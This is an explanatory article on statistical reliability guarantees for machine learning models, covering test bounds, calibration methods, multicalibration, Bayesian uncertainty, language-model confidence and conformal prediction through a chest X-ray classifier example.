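# Reliability guarantees for probabilistic machine learning models in deployment

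## What a reliability guarantee for a learned model says

A reliability guarantee for a machine learning model is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or how badly, the model will fail in use, provided that stated conditions hold. Most of the methods for producing these guarantees come from statistics, and some come from control theory and program verification. Guarantees are needed because a training algorithm sets a learned model's parameters from examples, and nobody writes its rules by hand. As Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, when a model mistakes a cat for a dog, an engineer cannot find the faulty line of code and repair it. Some errors will always remain, and the best an engineer can usually do is bound them.

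A probabilistic model outputs a probability for each possible answer, an interval for a forecast, or, if it controls something, a distribution over the actions it might take. An image classifier with K classes outputs K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For a chest X-ray these might be 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for heart failure and 0.10 for no finding. Training pushes the numbers towards the true probability of each class given the image, but they may not reach it, so on their own they guarantee nothing. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats them as a heuristic that may be arbitrarily overfitted, meaning that the numbers reflect accidents of the training examples.

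### Why the evidence has to come from fresh cases

A model that had memorised its training images would label them all correctly but might do no better than guessing on the next patient. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data into a training part and a test part the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains why training data alone are unsuitable for judging how a model will generalise.

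The statistical reason is short. Fix the model first, then draw new cases independently from one population. Each case now behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on "error" with some unknown probability p, so the number of errors among m cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(k or fewer errors) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) of (m choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j)

We can use the number of errors counted to work out which values of p remain plausible. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) credits the general form of this argument to a 2005 tutorial by Langford, who called the results test bounds. These bounds can be used to evaluate a finished classifier but not to train one. The argument fails on the training cases because the model depends on them.

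### The X-ray classifier

The running example is a hospital that plans to use a classifier that gives each chest X-ray a probability for every diagnosis on a fixed list. The hospital keeps 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses, called the calibration data, out of training and uses them to set a threshold or to check a claim before release. The classifier's answer may be a single diagnosis or a prediction set, which is a short list such as "pneumonia or heart failure". An answer counts as an error if it leaves out the true diagnosis. The hospital accepts errors in at most 10% of cases, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not a clinical standard. The number of X-rays is realistic. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that the models were validated on 1,092 anonymised images before a trial of chest X-ray software.

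Some mistakes are worse than others, so statisticians use a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is on one case. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Another is the share of a patient's tumours that the model missed. The risk is the expected loss over the cases the model will be used on, and with the 0-or-1 loss it is the error rate. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the average loss on the 1,000 calibration cases is an estimate of it.

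### Five questions

Any guarantee about a learned model should answer five questions. If a brochure or paper does not answer all five, the reader usually cannot tell what would count as a breach.

1. Which event or quantity does it bound? For the hospital this could be a wrong single diagnosis, a prediction set without the true diagnosis, or the share of tumours missed. A bound on one is no bound on the others.
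2. By what number? The target level α is the highest risk or error rate that the user accepts, here 0.10.
3. With what confidence? The 1,000 calibration cases are a sample and may be unluckily easy. The failure probability δ is the chance that the guarantee itself fails for this reason.
4. Averaged over what? The 10% may refer to all patients together, to each group of patients, or to each single image.
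5. Under which assumptions? Most often the assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense.

The answer to the fourth question can change the result by more than any plausible improvement of the model. Wiesbrock imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two competent testers each test this same system on 1,000 images and count the results correctly. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Wiesbrock takes the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany to be four to three, which would give an accuracy of 90.7%.

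The usual answer to the fifth question is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a finite archive, although each draw slightly changes the odds for the next. The text's smallest example has two numbers, each 0 or 1. The outcomes 01 and 10 have probability 3/8 each, and 00 and 11 have probability 1/8 each. The numbers tend to differ, so they are not independent, but they are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged. For the hospital, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled tomorrow's X-ray in among the 1,000 old ones, nobody could pick it out with better than a 1 in 1,001 chance.

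### What deployment adds

The hospital can ensure exchangeability in a test by splitting one archive at random, but it can't ensure it for next year's patients. They may be older than those in the archive, and the scanner may be new. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data than on internal data in all six studies it compared. The drop was sometimes small. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. But when the developers of one neural network tested it on an older group of trauma patients, its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it detects, hardly changed (85% against 86%), so a team that monitored only sensitivity would have missed the problem.

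*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, says that validation on held-out data from the same source "almost always overstates" real-world performance. It cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using when an outside evaluation at one large academic centre found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The binomial argument is still valid in such cases, but it supports a claim about the population that supplied the test cases, and the hospital needed a claim about a different population.

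The system itself also changes during deployment. If the hospital retrains the classifier in March, its January check applies to a model it no longer uses. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and they regard the evidence as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. In their view, an average benchmark score measures capability but does not establish reliability.

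### Kinds of guarantee

A *marginal* guarantee holds on average over everything random in the set-up, the calibration data included. Write C(X) for the prediction set for image X, and Y for the true diagnosis. Then

P(Y is not in C(X)) ≤ α

where the probability covers both the draw of the 1,000 calibration cases and the draw of the new patient. For the X-ray classifier: if hospitals repeated the whole exercise many times, each with its own calibration sample and one new patient, at most 10% of those patients would get a set without their true diagnosis. Conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into prediction sets, gives this guarantee for any sample size, and exchangeability is all it needs. The weakness is that a hospital draws its calibration sample once and then lives with it. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the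 coverage (the probability that the set contains the truth) typically lands between 88% and 92%. In nearly half of all possible samples it lands somewhat below 90%.

A *high-probability* guarantee closes that gap. Its other name, PAC, for "probably approximately correct", comes from the learning theory that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. With D for the calibration data, it reads

P( P(Y is not in C(X) | D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

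The inner probability is the error rate that this hospital's patients will face, and the outer one is taken over random draws of the calibration sample. For the X-ray classifier with δ = 0.05, this means that in at least 95% of possible calibration samples, the resulting system errs on no more than 10% of future patients. Exchangeability is no longer enough, so Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution. Without that assumption, the calibration scores may not settle near their true distribution as the sample grows.

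The hospital can use the binomial formula to set the maximum number of errors a classifier may make and still pass the check. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) sets this maximum at the largest k for which a classifier with a true error rate of α would have a probability of at most δ of making k or fewer errors. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the maximum is 84. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% or more has less than a 5% chance of making 84 or fewer errors. At a true rate of exactly 10%, it would have about an even chance of making 100 or fewer, so an observed error rate of 10% is weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. For losses that take only the values 0 and 1, no other method gives a more precise bound than this exact calculation, according to *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). However, the check also rejects many acceptable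 classifiers, and one with a true error rate of 9% fails roughly seven times in ten.

The 95% describes the rule, not the particular classifier that passed it, and it holds only if the data are used once. Suppose the developers try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 10%, and release whichever does best on the 1,000 cases. If the versions erred independently of each other, the chance that at least one passed with 84 errors or fewer would be about 63%. Versions of one model tend to err on the same images, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Marginal guarantees have the same limitation. Coverage is no longer assured once someone has used the calibration set to choose between two models, and Angelopoulos and colleagues ask their readers to explain why as an exercise.

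A *conditional* guarantee holds separately for each group or each input. For the X-ray classifier, it could mean that the error rate is at most 10% among patients over 75 and also at most 10% among those under 75. A marginal guarantee can hold even if the model fails an entire group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B the other 10%; the sets are always right for A and always wrong for B, and overall coverage is exactly 90%. Accuracy figures can also hide large differences. In the validation on 1,092 X-rays, accuracy was 80% for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and 81% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but the model found every pneumothorax and only 55% of the atelectases. For safety-relevant components, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes keeping both a guarantee for each operating situation and a summary that weights the situations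 by how often they occur. If the mix of situations changes, engineers can recompute the summary. Conditional guarantees are harder to give for individual inputs than for groups, and a useful one for every individual image is in general impossible without assumptions about the data.

*Worst-case* guarantees cover every input in a stated set rather than an average. For the X-ray classifier, one such guarantee would be that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixels in a particular image will alter the diagnosis. A guarantee of this form can be true but worthless, since a classifier that answers "no finding" for every image satisfies it. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues therefore set a stronger requirement in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. Their learner either abstains or gives an answer together with a radius η. The answer is correct unless an attacker has altered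 the input by η or more, or the true labelling rule lies outside the family of rules that the learner considers. The second exception matters a lot for chest X-rays, because nobody knows a family of rules that certainly contains the right one.

Some results are only *asymptotic*, meaning that they describe the limit as the amount of data grows indefinitely. For the X-ray classifier, such a result would be that the error rate tends to 10% as the number of calibration cases tends to infinity. Unless a further result gives the speed of convergence, the error rate at 1,000 cases could still be 10.5% or 30%, so a hospital with 1,000 cases cannot quote the limit as its guarantee. Asymptotic theory is still a reason to prefer one method over another. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend quantile regression, which estimates the upper and lower ends of an interval directly, partly because its intervals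 have conditional coverage in the limit.

### Models that act

Guarantees for probabilistic models that choose actions need a few more terms. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is in some state at each step, an agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the rule, often random, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes. The five questions still apply, but the event usually spans a whole run, such as "an infusion pump gives an overdose at some point in the next 1,000 steps". Exchangeability rarely holds, because each action influences which states come next.

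### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A test without failures shows only how the model performed in the past. The X-ray classifier could get all 1,000 test cases right and still make errors in use, since a classifier that errs on average once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of the same result.

A system can pass a test suite while failing many individual tests if the suite has a pass mark. The value of a pass depends on who chose the test cases. With a pass mark of 90%, one of Wiesbrock's two testers would have approved the cat-and-dog system and the other would have rejected it. A single failure does not by itself show that a system violates a statistical specification, which may allow one misclassified image in 10,000.

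A claim that failures will be rare in use needs a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and a reason to think that the test cases represent future ones. The hospital's 84 errors in 1,000 cases support a claim of "at most 10%". In safety engineering, "rare" can mean once in a million demands, which takes far more than 1,000 tests to support.

Sampling cannot show that failure is impossible. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, because a program has far too many possible inputs. He concluded that a proof of correctness should rest on the program's text alone. For a learned classifier, that text consists of a great many numbers with no individual meaning, which makes proofs laborious. More fundamentally, a proof of correctness needs a formal definition of the correct answer, and nobody has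 one for "an X-ray that shows pneumonia". Existing proofs concern narrower properties, such as stability under small changes to the pixels.

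## Probabilities that match observed frequencies

A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 0.70" will probably take the number at face value and expect seven in ten such patients to have pneumonia. If that is true of every number a classifier outputs, the classifier is *calibrated*. Meteorologists first studied this property in forecasts of rain. For a question with two answers, yes (Y = 1) and no (Y = 0), Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define it as

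P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a) = a, for every value a that f outputs

where f(X) is the probability that the model f gives for input X. When there are many possible diagnoses, researchers often check only the top one: if the model gives its leading diagnosis 0.70, that diagnosis should be right in 70% of such cases. This weaker version leaves the other probabilities on the list unchecked.

### Calibration error

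Few X-rays get exactly the same number, so the usual check groups them. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability, and in each bin find the gap between the mean stated probability and the observed share. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose that the hospital's 1,000 calibration cases came out like this (the numbers are invented):

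| Stated probability of pneumonia | X-rays | Mean stated | Share with pneumonia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–1 | 150 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

ECE = 0.5 · 0.03 + 0.15 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.10 + 0.1 · 0.15 + 0.15 · 0.14 = 0.061

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin it would be 0.031, because the underestimates in the first row would partly cancel the overestimates in later rows. Gupta and colleagues note that binning underestimates the error of a model with continuous output. Chance variation in small bins raises the estimate. Published values use anywhere from 5 to 15 bins, so they are only roughly comparable.

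A low ECE does not make a model useful. Of the 1,000 patients, 300 have pneumonia, so a program that ignores the image and outputs 0.30 for everyone has an ECE of zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that the perfectly calibrated models are exactly those that divide the inputs into groups, by any rule, and output the true frequency in each group. The program that always outputs 0.30 puts every patient in one group. A model that output each patient's true probability would also be calibrated, so the ECE does not distinguish it from this program.

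Proper scoring rules can. A scoring rule is a penalty for a stated probability q once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability p. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, list several, including the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and the Brier score, (q − Y)². The expected Brier score is

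p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and only the second term depends on q, so honesty is the best policy. This is not true of every plausible penalty. Under the absolute difference |q − Y|, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance expects to lose 0.42 by stating 0.70 and only 0.30 by stating 1.

The program that always outputs 0.30 has a Brier score of 0.21. The classifier in the table scores about 0.148 if we assign each X-ray the mean predicted probability of its bin, so it forecasts better despite its calibration error. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.007 of the classifier's score.

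### Three repairs

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, training can still lower the log loss by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the log loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore choose an overconfident one.

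The repairs leave the network alone and adjust its output, using calibration data.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts a classifier's probabilities with a single number, T. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each diagnosis, then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by T, which the developer chooses to minimise the log loss on the calibration data. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the diagnoses never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

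*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the frequency of the outcome does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and, wherever the average outcome falls as the score rises, merges the neighbouring cases and gives them their joint average. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, listed in order of score, become the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration cases.

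*Histogram binning* drops even that assumption. It sorts the cases by score, divides them into B bins with equal numbers of cases, and replaces each new score with the observed frequency in its bin. Bins of equal width also work. With those in the table above, a stated 0.94 would become 0.80.

On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.3% after temperature scaling, 2.7% after histogram binning and 5.0% after isotonic regression. On the five-layer network, histogram binning raised the ECE to 6.5%. A variant of temperature scaling with a full matrix of adjustable parameters overfitted the calibration data, and the 110-layer network had an ECE of 25.5% after it was applied.

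### Which repair carries a guarantee

Temperature scaling did best in those tests, but histogram binning is the method with a proven finite-sample guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n calibration cases, every one of the B output probabilities lies within ε of the true frequency in its bin, where

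ε = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The calibration cases and future cases must be independent draws from one distribution, but that distribution can be anything. Inside a bin, the outcomes behave like tosses of one coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from the coin's true probability. The factor B inside the logarithm pays for making the promise about all bins at once. The harder step was to show that the same cases can both fix the edges of the bins and fill them. They can, provided that the cases sitting exactly on the edges do not count towards the averages.

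For the hospital, 1,000 cases (n), five bins (B) and δ = 0.05 give ε ≈ 0.12. An output of 0.80 then means a true frequency between 0.68 and 0.92, which is a wide range. Using ten bins would distinguish more finely between patients but raise ε to 0.17. Reducing ε to 0.05 with five bins would take about 5,300 cases. The formula is conservative. In tests on credit-card defaults with ten bins, 500 cases were enough to bring the error below 0.1 for 90% of predictions, while the theory for this weaker, on-average guarantee requires 1,500.

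Temperature scaling cannot have a guarantee of this kind, however large the calibration set. Gupta and colleagues proved this for every method that maps different scores to different probabilities. Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate why. In both, scores have so many decimals that no two patients share one. In hospital A, every patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia whatever the score. In hospital B, each exact score belongs either only to sick patients or only to healthy ones, and the two kinds of score alternate so finely and irregularly that no sample reveals a pattern. A million calibration cases from A would therefore look just like a million from B. An output of 0.5 is right for everyone in A but off by 0.5 for everyone in B, while an output near 0 or 1 is off by about 0.5 in A. No such method can therefore guarantee a small error for every possible distribution. The proof implies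 that ε cannot be below (0.5 − δ)/2, or 0.225 for δ = 0.05.

The impossibility result does not apply to binning, because binning merges many scores into one output and its guarantee covers only the merged group, whose frequency 200 cases can estimate. It does not apply to isotonic regression either, because that also merges scores. A case like hospital B is unlikely in practice, since real frequencies usually change smoothly with the score. This is why temperature scaling works as well as it does, but the smoothness is an assumption about the data. A developer can also combine the approaches by fitting a smooth curve to the scores before binning them. Gupta and Ramdas found that this helped in the credit-card tests.

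### Calibration within many groups

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.30 for 200 patients. Half are under 75, and 10% of them have pneumonia. The other half are over 75, and 50% of them have it. The output is calibrated across all 200 patients, but it is too high for the younger group and too low for the older one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses a lender who assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the lender is calibrated on the community but still turns away every member who would have repaid.

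*Multicalibration* is a conditional guarantee for every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap and may be very numerous, such as all groups that a combination of four attributes can define. For every group and every output v, the average true probability among the group's members who received v must lie within a tolerance of v. Requiring this for every conceivable subset would amount to requiring perfect predictions, so the collection contains only groups that a limited computation can identify from the data.

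The training algorithm looks for a group and an output value where the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds none. Applying this procedure to an existing model does not increase its squared error. A simple bound on the number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/tolerance and of 1/(share of the smallest group). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on that bound and show that, for rich collections of groups, finding a group whose predictions are off by more than the tolerance can be as computationally hard as some learning problems that have no known efficient solution.

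### Bayesian networks and ensembles

Another approach builds uncertainty into the model. An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over them. The developer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule then gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the training labels. The model's prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical versions approximate it. A *deep ensemble* is a simpler method that averages the probabilities from several networks, say five, trained from different random starting points.

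The average leaves out information about the spread among the networks. If all five give 0.5 for pneumonia, the image is probably ambiguous. If three give 0.8 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the networks disagree, perhaps because they have seen few images like this one. More training data could resolve the disagreement but not the ambiguity. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), from the Munich research centre MCML, explains that, in general, a single distribution can express ambiguity, but expressing a model's lack of knowledge takes several. It introduces a software package that compares about 20 such methods.

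Bayesian models also yield credible intervals, which contain an unknown quantity with, say, 90% probability given the data. If the quantity is actually drawn from the prior and the data from the model, these intervals contain the quantity 90% of the time, because the probability is 90% for each possible data set and therefore 90% on average over data sets.

Without those conditions, the figure can be far off. Suppose a technician is estimating how much brighter a new scanner's images are than the old one's. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The 90% credible interval is then half the measured value, plus or minus 1.16. If the true difference is 0, the interval would contain it in 98% of repeated measurements. If the true difference is 3, which is very unlikely under the prior, the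 interval would contain it in only 25%. Using more measurements would bring both rates close to 90%, but would not correct an error in the model. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 1, the intervals contain the true difference only about 59% of the time, even after thousands of measurements.

Developers mostly choose a neural network's prior over weights for convenience, and it's hard to say what a correct prior would be. Henning (2026) writes in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the prior determines the answer where data are rare. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles therefore need the same checks on fresh data as any other model. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large comparison of Bayesian and other methods on data that differed from the training data. Accuracy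 and calibration both got worse as the difference grew, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

### The stated confidence of language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A to D can serve as the model's confidence in each answer. For open questions, a researcher can sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is, which works even when a company doesn't disclose token probabilities.

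In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to four sets of questions from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers attribute this to training on the log loss. If a model put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training should lead to such an easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can predict its own answer before writing it. Calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step before answering, and in models further trained to follow instructions.

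Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of that further training. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, using token probabilities. Tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. Tuning accounted for most of the increase. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message is thus a simple partial remedy.

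Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

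Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the reward. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected reward becomes p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. On the question set used for training, the penalty cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward. On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the penalty, so much of the gain did not carry over. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss on competition mathematics, which they avoid by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

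Measurements on commercial models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and the worst scored 0.367. The one human volunteer scored 0.105 and got 70.5% of answers right. Brier scores reflect knowledge as well as calibration, so this ranking does not measure calibration alone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) directly compares stated confidence with accuracy for newer models. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find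 and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

The gap was much larger on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick and then attempt conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved to be well-posed and still open, its stated chances averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes. It resolved 9, or 10%. The ECE was 0.51, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Selecting problems with high stated chances does not explain the gap, because a calibrated forecaster's stated chances match the observed frequencies at every value. The model's stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems. It resolved 4 of the 17 to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the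 other 70.

A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of this activity gives well-calibrated estimates of accuracy, but that the stated confidence follows an almost unrelated direction. Users without access to the internals can still apply histogram binning to the stated numbers, since it needs only scores and outcomes. How much that helps depends on how well the stated numbers rank correct answers above wrong ones. Binning would turn the forecasts about conjectures into low but informative probabilities. GPT-5.6-sol stated between 90% and 100% confidence for almost all its answers, so a single bin over that range would replace 98% with about 82% nearly every time. That number would be calibrated, but it would barely help a user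 decide which answers to check.

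## Prediction sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A doctor can use a calibrated probability to judge how far to trust one diagnosis. Conformal prediction instead gives the doctor a list of diagnoses, and these lists contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This holds for any distribution of patients, even if the underlying classifier is badly calibrated.

Angelopoulos and Bates credit the coverage theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2020), Barber, Candès and colleagues trace the split version to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002 and Vovk and colleagues in 2005. The full version uses all labelled cases for both training and calibration, which takes more computation.

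### The procedure

For the hospital, n = 1,000 and α = 0.1.

1. Choose a score that is high when the model considers an answer a bad fit for the image. The simplest is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the true diagnosis for each calibration X-ray.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 · 0.9 = 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st score.
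4. For a new X-ray, score every diagnosis on the list and put those that score no higher than the threshold into the prediction set.

If the 901st score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for heart failure and 0.10 for no finding gets the set "pneumonia or heart failure". An image with 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a single diagnosis, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets all three.

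A better classifier would have a lower threshold, say 0.40, so its sets would include only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.60. The first image would then get pneumonia alone. The third would get an empty set, which cannot contain the right diagnosis but at least warns the doctor that no diagnosis was probable enough to include.

### Why the coverage holds

Take the score of the new patient's true diagnosis and add it to the 1,000 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and the developers fixed the scoring rule without looking at these cases, every ordering of the 1,001 scores is equally likely. The new score therefore has the same chance of being the smallest, the second smallest, or any other rank up to the largest. (Assume for now that no two scores are equal.) The true diagnosis enters the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 901st calibration score, which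 happens exactly when it is among the 901 smallest of the 1,001. So

P(Y is in C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = 901/1,001 ≈ 0.9001

The procedure tests every diagnosis on the list, including the new patient's true one, so it works even though nobody knows which one is true.

Because k is rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can raise coverage but not lower it. The "+1" in the formula makes only a small difference at this sample size. Without it, k would be 900 and coverage would be 900/1,001, or 89.9%, just short of the target. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the set has to include every answer.

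The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of diagnoses, large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time. A bad model's sets therefore still reach the 90% rate, but they are too large to be useful.

### Choosing the score

The simplest score gives the smallest sets on average, but it covers hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets. If the classifier's probabilities were perfect, one would add diagnoses to the set, most likely first, until their probabilities totalled 90%. The adaptive score for a diagnosis is this running total, including the diagnosis itself. For the image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the scores are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00. The calibration data then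 determine the total at which to stop, which may be well above 0.90 if the classifier is overconfident.

The same method works for numerical predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for two to six days. The score is how far the true value falls outside this interval, and it is negative if the value falls inside. A threshold of 1 widens the interval to between one and seven days, while a threshold of −0.5 narrows it to between 2.5 and 5.5 days.

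Researchers usually compare methods by the average size of their sets or intervals at equal coverage. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a trick that can lower this average without making the predictions more useful. A method could give 5% of patients, picked at random, an empty set and give everyone else a set with 94.7% coverage. Overall coverage would still be 90%, and under some conditions the average size would fall. The paper proposes also measuring how much the interval for a given input changes when the algorithm runs again.

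### One hospital, one calibration sample

Once a hospital has drawn its calibration sample, its actual coverage is a fixed number, the share of future patients whose true diagnosis scores no higher than the threshold. If the cases are independent draws and no scores are equal, we know exactly how this number varies from one sample to another. Replace each score by its percentile among all patients. The percentiles of n random patients behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is

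√( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) )

For a target of 90%, this gives:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st score | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
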